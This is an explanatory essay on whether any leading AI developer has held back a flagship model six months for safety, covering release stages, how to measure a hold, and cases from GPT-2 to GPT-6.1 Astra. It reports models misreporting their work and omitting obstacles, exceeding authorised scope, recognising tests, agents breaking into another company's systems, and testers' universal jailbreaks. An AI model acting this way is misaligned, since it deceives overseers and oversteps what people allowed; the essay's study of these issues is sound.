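# Whether a leading AI developer has publicly delayed a flagship model by six months for safety

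## The question and the path from training to release

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build and sell access to general-purpose AI models, programs that can write, code and answer questions on almost any subject. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped write. A developer therefore has a strong reason to release a finished model quickly. Yet the same companies warn that their models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and most of them have promised in writing to hold a model back if their protections fall short.

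Has any leading AI developer publicly kept a flagship model from general release for six months or more on safety grounds? The answer may still change, since at least one developer, Anthropic, was holding models back in early December 2026.

A hold is any period in which a developer chooses to keep a trained model from general release, whatever the motive. A six-month safety delay is a hold that meets the question's five conditions. First, it lasts at least six months. Second, the developer is a leading one, which usually means OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Third, the model is a flagship, meaning the most capable general-purpose model that the developer has or plans to sell at the time, so a shelved side project doesn't count. Fourth, the reason is safety, not a shortage of chips or a marketing plan. Fifth, outsiders can check both the hold and the reason from public evidence.

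People use "delay" to describe different events in a model's development, so it helps to know what happens between the start of training and release to customers.

### From pretraining to general release

Pretraining comes first and uses the most computing power. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, and the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Bengio and colleagues say pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but still needs a lot of refinement. At this stage the developer decides when to start, how large a model to train, which data to leave out and how well to guard the weights against theft.

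Outsiders see almost none of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for its next training run, or will see the day it begins. A developer can give outsiders access, but it decides whether to do so and on what terms. Anthropic let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, review internal data and interview staff, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

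Later training, called post-training, turns the base model into something a person would want to use. Developers show it worked examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises bad ones. They also decide what the model should refuse to do. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers usually alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. Someone at the company judges when the model is good enough, so it may have no single day on which it is finished. This makes a delay hard to measure in months.

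Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described much the same sequence in a 2024 interview that The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* summarises. He said pretraining can take months and is followed by fine-tuning, then by internal tests and outside audits, often with AI safety groups in the United States and Britain.

In safety testing, a developer checks what harm the model could do. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it must have in place at each level of dangerous capability. A capability threshold is a level at which the policy (or a law) requires stronger safeguards. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reviewed, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science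 degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. If tests show that a model can do that, Anthropic must protect the model better. METR counted twelve companies with such policies and found capability thresholds in nine of the policies.

At this point the developer decides whether its model has crossed a threshold and which safeguards must follow. Outside testers may take part if the developer lets them, and the public usually has to wait for whatever the company chooses to publish. A good result is not final. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so testing can miss a dangerous capability. Partly for this reason, many developers also test during training and after release, so "the testing stage" is a simplification.

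Customers buy a product that includes more than the model. GPT-5 is a model, for instance, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. One such filter is the misuse classifier, a separate system that detects and blocks harmful requests. Because the classifier is separate, a developer that is unhappy with it can keep working on it for months after the model is finished. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic gave a reason of this kind when it postponed the general release of some models in November 2026.

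Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks", which are prompting methods that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their defences.

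Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff and systems use the model for real work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development because the system is already doing tasks and producing value, though only inside the company. It may write code, run experiments or help to train its successor. It may also have fewer restrictions than a product. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. The developer decides which employees can use the model, what it may access and who monitors it. OpenAI, for example, describes an alignment check for its GPT-6 Astra model (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend) that can block internal use.

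Because internal deployment involves no customers, it produces no user reports, no independent tests and little press coverage. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators can't reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist or what they can do. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, begins to fill this gap by requiring large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but the summaries are confidential and nobody independent verifies them. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has voluntarily gone further and started working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access.

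A developer may therefore already be using and benefiting from a model that it is holding back from customers. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that staff "widely used" its Mythos model in the later stages of its development, and they cite a fourfold average productivity gain that the company reported from Mythos Preview.

The developer may next give limited access to outside partners, either before general release or instead of it. More people then know what the model is like, but only those the developer has chosen. The developer also sets the terms, including what partners may do with the model, and the arrangement can go on indefinitely.

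General release is when any ordinary customer can use the model, through an app, a paid interface for programmers or a download. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still tighten a classifier or withdraw the model after release. Releasing an open-weight model, whose weights people can download, is close to irrevocable because the developer can't recall copies from other people's computers.

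Outsiders get a good view of the model only at this stage. Users report faults, researchers run their own tests and rivals probe for weaknesses. This is also when a developer normally publishes the system card, a safety report that sets out the model's test results and safeguards. European rules follow a similar timetable. According to Kwon and Casper, the detailed report on a model is due when the developer puts the model on the market. A developer that holds a model back may therefore also delay the documents that would explain why. A company can publish earlier, as Anthropic did when it disclosed detailed test results for Mythos, including its leap in hacking ability, before release.

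### Three places to stop

A developer worried about a model can stop at three points on this path. It can pause training, either by postponing the start or by interrupting a run. OpenAI did this for two weeks in 2026, when it suspended some of its most advanced training to make its systems more secure. A developer can also pause internal deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how staff tried a model built for long tasks and saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI cut off access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored access for some staff. Finally, a developer can pause general release, which still lets it train and use the model.

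Only a pause in general release is a release delay, because only then is there a trained model that customers could have had and didn't get. A pause in training may well push the release back too, but nobody can say by how much. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the release could slip but that its timing was already unclear, so there was no date from which to measure a delay. The developer might also make up the lost weeks later.

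Whether a developer delayed a release is a separate question from which kind of pause does the most good. A pause in training may be more useful, since it can slow the growth of dangerous abilities, while a pause in release only restricts who may use them. Kwon and Casper lend some support to this view by describing internal deployment as upstream of everything a company later sells. A developer that has not delayed a release could therefore still have done something more useful.

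The three stops are easy to confuse because the terms for them are ambiguous. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that "deploy" in existing rules can usually mean more than public release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use. A promise not to deploy a model therefore may or may not cover use by the developer's own staff. METR avoids this confusion by counting policies with conditions for halting deployment (nine of the twelve) separately from those with conditions for halting development (eight). Newspapers are less careful. Mathur's headline, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, could lead a hurried reader to expect a new model in January, when Anthropic had actually moved the start of pretraining to that month.

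An invented case shows how much depends on the distinction. Suppose a leading developer plans to begin pretraining a flagship model on 4 January 2030 and release it on 23 August. Events go as follows.

| Date | What happens | What the company is pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2030 | The company postpones pretraining for six weeks to guard the weights better | Training |
| 15 February | Pretraining begins | Nothing |
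| 1 August | Staff start to use the model | Nothing |
| 15 August | The model deletes files that nobody asked it to touch, and the company withdraws it from staff | Internal deployment |
| 12 September | Staff get it back, and the remaining work resumes four weeks late | Nothing |
| 1 November | The model is ready for sale, but the company announces that it will wait for a better misuse classifier | General release |
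| 10 January 2031 | Forty partner firms receive limited access | General release |
| 15 March | Anyone can buy access | Nothing |

This model's release doesn't count as a six-month safety delay, even though customers get it 204 days (more than six and a half months) after the planned date and safety accounts for the whole gap. The hold lasted only about four and a half months, from 1 November to 15 March. The weeks the company lost earlier don't add to it, and the partners' access in January doesn't shorten it, because ordinary customers still had to wait.

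Now suppose instead that the company had trained the model without interruption, had it ready on 23 August and held it until 23 February. Customers would have received it almost three weeks sooner than in the first version, but this time the hold would have lasted the full six months. The hold is easy to measure in both versions because the invented company states the day its model was ready.

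## When six months of waiting count as a delay

The length of a hold is the time from its start to general release. The release date is usually easy to establish because the developer announces it. The start date is harder to establish. The company in the invented case above stated the day its model was ready, but real developers seldom do, so outsiders have to pick some other event as the start. There are four reasonable choices, and for the same model one can give a wait of seven months and another no wait at all.

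### Four ways to start the clock

One option is to count from the end of training, which gives the longest wait. But that wait includes post-training and other work, much of which a developer would do even if it cared only about revenue. Counting this way also overstates the delay when a developer builds several products on one base model, since the base may already be a year old when the latest version comes out on schedule. To use this start date, outsiders need the developer to say when training ended, and they need to know which stage of training it means.

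Counting from the first public showing takes much less evidence. A dated demonstration, a blog post, or a product in which people could try the model is enough. But the result then depends on when the developer publicized the model. This method would count a delay if a developer showed a model early to attract attention, and would leave out a year in which a developer kept a model secret before releasing it.

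Measuring a delay from the planned launch date is closer to what people ordinarily mean by the word. A train due at nine that leaves at eleven is two hours late, regardless of when it was built or when passengers first saw it at the platform. But AI developers rarely publish their planned launch dates. The plan also has to predate the safety concern, because a developer that names its original date afterwards can pick an earlier one to make the delay look longer. A developer that allowed six months for safety work from the outset would not be late by this measure, even though customers waited for that work. Plans can also go wrong before there is anything to release, as happened in the invented case.

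Finally, one can count from the date on which the model would have shipped after ordinary testing, even if the developer never announced a release date. This requires estimating when the model was otherwise good enough to sell and how long comparable models spend in testing, so the date will be approximate. Evidence might come from the developer's earlier releases, outside testers or internal documents.

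This last option fits the word "delay" best, despite the guesswork, because it counts only the time when customers could have had the model but didn't. A planned launch date is good evidence of when that time began, as long as the model was on course to be ready by then. Counting from the end of training is still useful because it gives the longest possible wait. If even that is under six months, the wait is too short to qualify. The case for calling it a delay is weak if the wait reaches six months only when counted from the end of training.

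This standard can make a developer look cautious only because its rivals rush. If every developer cut testing to a week, one that took two months would look seven weeks late. That seems right, because it would have held back a model that its rivals would have sold. The reverse case is more awkward. If every developer tested for six months, none would count as having delayed, even though the industry would be at its most careful. A six-month delay is a departure from normal practice, and we can infer little from a short delay about how carefully anyone tested.

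### How long ordinary testing takes

Normal practice has changed a lot since 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, down from months. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them recalled that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

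Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes similar haste. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, first got an early version in late January, less than two weeks before release. The model's output so often included remarks that it was probably in a test that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without a lot more work. Anthropic's staff, short of time, used the model to fix the software that was testing it. The company acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could interfere with its own testing this way.

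OpenAI's later releases allow rough estimates of how long testing takes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the flagship it began to release on 3 September 2026, describes a test built in response to the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. OpenAI therefore designed the test, ran it and had its results in less than eight weeks. OpenAI tested the next Astra model, released on 17 November, on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that became public between June and August, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). It presumably couldn't have run the complete test before August, which leaves at most three and a half months for the test before the release.

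These are single tests, and a developer runs many of them at once and starts some during training, so their durations can't be added together to get a total. Still, they suggest that ordinary testing of a flagship in 2026, once the model is otherwise ready, takes weeks and perhaps as much as three months. An error of a few weeks in that estimate could change whether a hold of about six months counts as a delay, though it would hardly matter for a hold of a year.

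### Slips, stages and limited access

A release can also run late for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI delayed its 2025 open-weight model twice in one summer, first for a reason unrelated to safety and then for safety. In June Sam Altman, the chief executive, moved the launch to later in the summer because, he wrote, the research team had done something unexpected and amazing. In July he postponed it again, with no new date, for extra safety checks. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*, a Russian news report, quotes his explanation that OpenAI couldn't take the model back once it was out. It also reports that Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice-president, called the model phenomenal and asked for more time to perfect it, which sounds more like ordinary polishing.

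OpenAI announced an indefinite postponement on 11 July and published the model 25 days later, on 5 August. When a developer gives no date, outsiders can't tell at the time whether it will wait for a year or just doesn't want to miss a third deadline.

In a staged release, the wait should be measured until ordinary customers have the model. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on the first day and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", so the stages add only days to the wait. Stages can last much longer, as when OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps over almost nine months of 2019. The wait for Claude Mythos also continued while selected organisations used it and the public could not buy it.

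A hold ends once ordinary customers can use the model, even if the developer still restricts some of what it can do. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, subscribers to several paid ChatGPT plans could use it immediately, according to Infobae. But OpenAI tightened its default limits on help with hacking so much that the model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Only a small, separately approved group was to get a version that refuses less. Security researchers may reasonably feel that they are still waiting, but this is a restriction on a released product.

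### GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-4 is a natural candidate for a six-month delay because OpenAI publicly documented a long wait before its release. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to the safety appendix to its technical report. OpenAI released it to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 14 March 2023 and said in that day's launch post that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model. Counted from the end of training, the wait was more than six months, between 195 and 225 days depending on the day in August.

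Even that depends on when the wait ended. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a new Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Microsoft described the model behind it only as a more powerful successor to the one in ChatGPT, then confirmed on 14 March that it had been GPT-4. If the Bing preview counts as the release, the wait was 160 to 190 days, and it reached six months only if the model had finished training by 7 August 2022. March is the better date, though, because the preview had a waiting list, which made it closer to limited access than to general release.

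GPT-4's wait was 35 days if it is counted from the first public showing instead. OpenAI never published a planned launch date, but the *New York Times* reported in February 2023, before the launch, that in autumn 2022 the company was planning to release GPT-4 in early 2023. By that plan, GPT-4 launched roughly on time.

Ordinary testing apparently took much longer in 2022 than it does now. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and OpenAI said in its announcement that the series of models behind it had finished training early that year. OpenAI was already selling other models from the series, so it hadn't held the series back for ten months, but the gap does show that a long wait between the end of training and a new product was not unusual. OpenAI also wrote that GPT-4 "finished training" in August and that it improved the model afterwards, which suggests that pretraining ended in August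 and much of the post-training was still to do. That work made GPT-4 safer, but it also made the model follow instructions, and customers wouldn't have paid for it otherwise.

The same appendix, however, lists worries about a race between developers as one reason for the months of safety work before launch. If OpenAI meant this, some of the wait was extra time that a company without those worries would have skipped. But nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the extra time came to two weeks or four months, and the wait counts as a six-month delay only if all of it was extra.

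The appendix also reports a forecast that people who cite GPT-4 as a six-month delay tend to leave out. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching the model might affect the race, and they predicted that delaying the launch by *a further* six months would slow the race down. OpenAI had that option and released the model anyway. GPT-4 went through a long period of testing and refinement, but on the available evidence, that period was not a six-month delay.

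### The first Claude

Anthropic's first model is a better example. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. It said it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic launched Claude commercially on 14 March 2023, the same day GPT-4 launched. Businesses had to apply for access, but the public could use Claude through Poe, Quora's chat app, so March is a reasonable date for its general release.

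Anthropic's explanation differs from OpenAI's in an important way. OpenAI described work that filled the time until GPT-4 was ready. Anthropic described a choice not to sell, and the choice ended because competitors had caught up rather than because some test had finished. This is what one would expect a hold to look like. (Whether fear of speeding up a race counts as a safety reason is another matter.)

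The length is harder to establish. If training ended on 31 May 2022, at the end of spring, Claude waited 287 days in all. Ordinary testing has to come off that total, and the answer depends on how much:

| Allowance for ordinary testing | Hold begins | Length of hold |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 30 June 2022 | 257 days (about eight and a half months) |
| Three months | 31 August 2022 | 195 days (just over six months) |
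| Six months | 30 November 2022 | 104 days (about three and a half months) |

The break-even point is three and a half months. Claude passes comfortably by the standards of 2026 but fails by those of GPT-4, the obvious comparison from the same period. Claude's case would be stronger if training ended earlier, which the word "spring" allows.

Anthropic was also a young company with no product in 2022, so even if it had wanted to sell Claude that summer, it would have needed time to build a service, find customers and hire support staff. None of that time counts as part of the hold. The model it launched was a later version than the one it had trained in the spring, and it isn't clear that customers would have wanted the earlier one. A six-month hold is quite possible, perhaps likely, but the public dates aren't precise enough to establish it.

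### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra at least had a planned launch date. OpenAI had meant to launch the model in October, but confirmed on Monday 28 September 2026 that it would not release it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story earlier that day, reported that the launch had been only days or weeks away, according to Reporter.gr's Greek article *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*.

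GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on honesty about its own work and on what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, or whether a model keeps to what the user has allowed. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and according to Reporter.gr it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

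GPT-6 Astra had set a demanding standard for staying within authorised limits. In the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when run without the usual safeguards. OpenAI reported 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained GPT-6.1 Astra's failure as partly a matter of balance. OpenAI wants a model to stay within its limits but also to keep working when it meets an obstacle, and the new model had become less "lazy". These aims could conflict, since a model that learns not to give up at an obstacle may also learn to carry on when it lacks permission.

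Most headlines described the model as cancelled rather than delayed. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites the *New York Times* as saying that OpenAI scrapped the release. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, drawing on Reuters, notes that OpenAI gave no new date. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer, which also suggests that it won't release this one.

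OpenAI did release a cheaper model from the same family, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). It rated this model as more likely than the previous Terra model to stay within scope and to be honest about what had blocked it. A headline saying that "GPT-6.1" was released in October is therefore accurate, but it refers to Terra, not to the model OpenAI withheld.

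On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. That was 50 days after the confirmation on 28 September, or "nearly two months", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) put it. But the delay for customers should be counted from October, when OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra. They waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned, depending on the intended October date, and got a better Astra.

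It's not clear that GPT-6.2 fixed the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on launch day, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The blogger thezvi quotes its main finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*: the two GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the two problems that sank GPT-6.1 Astra. Infobae reports that OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

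The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its bar within seven weeks, because the model that OpenAI dropped may have been much worse than GPT-6.2 Astra. The similar scores on the other tests, especially those with long tasks, suggest that OpenAI did bring the scope problem under control. thezvi is less reassured, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test. He argues that if scores only hold steady under those conditions, OpenAI is losing ground.

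This affects what the wait achieved, but not the length of the hold. The length also doesn't depend on how closely the two models are related. OpenAI may have built GPT-6.2 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 and repaired it with further training, in which case the "cancelled" model came out a few weeks late under a new number, or it may have started from something else. In both cases, customers got the better Astra on 17 November.

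### Models that never come out

It would be strange to leave out cancelled models, even though "delay" ordinarily implies that a model is still coming, and the length of a delay can't be calculated without a release date. A developer that finished a flagship, judged it unsafe and then sold nothing better for a year would have held back more than one that released the same model after six months. If the rule counted only the second, a developer could keep a delay out of the count by calling it a cancellation.

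The opposite mistake is to keep counting the delay for as long as a cancelled model stays unreleased. If the count starts in October 2026, GPT-6.1 Astra will become a six-month safety delay in April 2027 just by staying unreleased, even though OpenAI's customers have had a successor since November. Every other finished flagship that a developer abandoned over a safety problem would also qualify after six months, however quickly the developer replaced it.

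A better rule is to stop the clock at general release of either the model itself or a successor from the same developer that is at least as capable. This follows from the definition of a flagship. Once something as good or better is on sale, the old model has lost that place and customers are no longer going without. If S is the start of the hold, R the release of the model, N the release of such a successor and T today's date, then

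length of hold = (the earliest of R, N and T) − S.

If neither release has happened yet, T is the earliest date and the result is a minimum. Medical statisticians treat patients who are still alive at the end of a study in the same way. They don't know how long such a patient will live, so they record that the patient survived at least as long as the study lasted.

The successor has to be at least as capable as the model held back, because otherwise a developer could claim to have ended a hold by releasing something minor. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, doesn't qualify as a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra. It costs far less to run, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI advises using other models for the most complex coding. GPT-6.2 Astra probably meets the condition, though a direct comparison with the shelved model would settle the question. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI means it to be its most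 capable model for complex professional work, and OpenAI had said in September that it expected its future models to surpass the one it was shelving.

This rule measures only how long a delay lasted, so OpenAI might fairly complain that it understates what the company did. OpenAI gave up a finished model days or weeks before launch, which may have been a greater sacrifice than a long wait for a minor product. It makes sense to record GPT-6.1 Astra as a cancellation, with its dates, and to say separately that the gap it left lasted between 17 and 47 days.

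The table below shows the wait for all three models from each of the four start dates. The wait ends at general release for GPT-4 and Claude, and at the release of its successor for GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Clock starts at | GPT-4 | First Claude | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 195 to 225 days | About 287 days or more | Unknown |
| First public showing | 35 days | About two months, from the first published comparisons by outside testers | 50 days, from the confirmation that it existed |
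| Planned launch | Roughly none | No known plan | 17 to 47 days |
| End of ordinary testing | Unknown, but probably well under six months | 104 to 257 days | 17 to 47 days |

The bottom two rows match for GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI was close to launching it. If the tests had gone well, the model would have shipped in October.

If a hold is still running after two months, the right verdict is "at least two months", and it would be wrong to call it either a success or a failed candidate yet. It becomes a six-month hold on the day it passes six months, even if the developer hasn't said when it will end. Anthropic disclosed its release pause on 30 November 2026, so by early December the pause had been public for only days. Counted from the disclosure, it would have to last until 30 May 2027 to reach six months.

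## Which developers and which models count

A delay matters more when the developer is one of the few at the frontier and the model is the best it could sell. If a small start-up kept its best model off the market for a year, few people outside the company would notice. A loose definition of "leading developer" or "flagship" would include cases that have little to do with the question.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is a borderline case for both "leading developer" and "flagship model." OpenAI withheld its best language model for almost nine months and said publicly that it feared misuse, but it was then a small research lab with no product to sell.

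### The top three developers in late 2026

"The top three" can mean the developers with the best models, the highest revenue or the most computing power. By capability, they are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that all three launched new flagships within ten days in November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points. The model overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later.

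Third place was less clear earlier in the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data to June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 154.6, with error ranges that overlapped almost completely, so Meta could reasonably have been ranked third in June.

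Revenue is harder to compare. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), and about $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion. OpenAI told investors in October that its annual rate was $50 billion, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic looks well ahead, but it records the full price of some sales made through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. Google is hard to place because some of its AI revenue comes through search, advertising and cloud contracts that also cover other things.

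In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI names the five developers it believes had the most computing power available in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI began with American companies because it knows them best, so the list may leave out a Chinese rival.

Ranking developers by the chips they own changes which ones count as leading. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

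| Measure | Companies at the top |
|---|---|
| Capability of the best model, November 2026 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Revenue from AI, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, with Google unclear |
| Computing power available, 2025–2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, in no stated order |
| Computing power owned, end of 2025 | Google, then Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in some order |

Capability is the best measure of a leading developer for this question, because a hold deprives customers of something only if they can't easily buy an equal model elsewhere. A leading developer is therefore one of the three whose best general-purpose models score highest on independent tests when the hold begins.

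The date on which a developer's rank is judged matters because a developer that holds back its best model while rivals release theirs will fall in the rankings, and it would make no sense to stop calling it a leader for that reason. Revenue and computing power are still worth knowing, since a company with many paying customers has more to lose by waiting than a lab with none.

### What makes a model a flagship

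A speech or video tool doesn't count as a flagship because it isn't general-purpose. Google could withhold a video generator for years and still sell its best model for writing, coding and analysis.

A small model usually doesn't count as a flagship because the developer has a better one. Price is a useful clue to which model is better. TecAdmin lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $40 for a million of output, while GPT-6.2 Sol, launched the same day, costs a quarter as much. The choice should be based on test results, though, because small models occasionally score highest. OpenAI's o1-mini led Epoch AI's index for 96 days from September 2024, until the full o1 replaced it.

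Two names can also refer to the same underlying model, as with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts who can use it. Anthropic's November flagship was therefore on general sale as Fable 5.2, even though Mythos 5.2 was not.

A research prototype should count if the developer was going to turn it into a product. Developers build many prototypes that they never intend to sell, and keeping one of those in the laboratory isn't a delay. Outsiders may have to infer the developer's plans from a product announcement, or from a rival selling something similar. Without a rule like this, a developer could exempt any model by calling it research.

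### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could continue a text for several paragraphs and do some translation, summarising and question answering, although OpenAI hadn't trained it for those tasks.

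It also set records on several language tests. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%. The previous best was 63.7%, and people score more than 92%. But its writing was unreliable. OpenAI judged about half of its attempts on familiar topics reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

OpenAI feared that people would use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and send spam and phishing messages. It therefore published only a version about a twelfth of the size, and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build their own copy, but wanted to limit how many organisations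 did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

OpenAI then released the larger versions one at a time:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The larger versions carried too much risk of misuse |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | Partners had begun their studies, and several groups had built their own copies |
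| 5 November | 1.5 billion | The largest model was only slightly more convincing, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

The last date comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) and makes the wait for the full model 264 days.

#### What the partners found

OpenAI used the time partly to let outsiders study the larger models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes agreements with four research groups, each reached after extensive negotiation. The universities of Oregon and Texas studied bias and the statistical detection of machine-written text. The other two groups produced the results most relevant to OpenAI's fears.

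At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article and had it write the rest. They chose the three or four most readable of each version's 20 attempts and asked people whether the stories were credible. About 66% said yes for the 355-million-parameter version and about 75% for the two larger ones, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article. An earlier summary by OpenAI gave 72% for one group of readers, compared with 83% for genuine articles. Many people who noticed a factual error explained it away because the story seemed plausible.

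Hand-picking the best attempts shows the model at its most convincing, so Kreps and McCain then automated the process and tested more of the output. People rated the output's credibility out of 10, and the averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model.

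That argument has the same weakness as any staged release. If a developer compares each model only with the one before, several small increases in risk can lead it to release a model it would have refused to release at the start. The rise from 6.07 to 6.91 is more than four times the increase OpenAI cited.

The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested a malicious use of GPT-2 by training it further on writing from white supremacists, Marxists, jihadist Islamists and anarchists. The resulting models could produce consistent propaganda for each ideology. The danger OpenAI described was therefore technically real, at least for someone with the skill to adapt the model.

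Detection offered only partial protection. OpenAI built a detector that recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, but the company had said in August that a useful one would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both machine-written and genuine posts. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 genuine ones, so about five in every six warnings would be false.

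#### Misuse, copies and the charge of publicity

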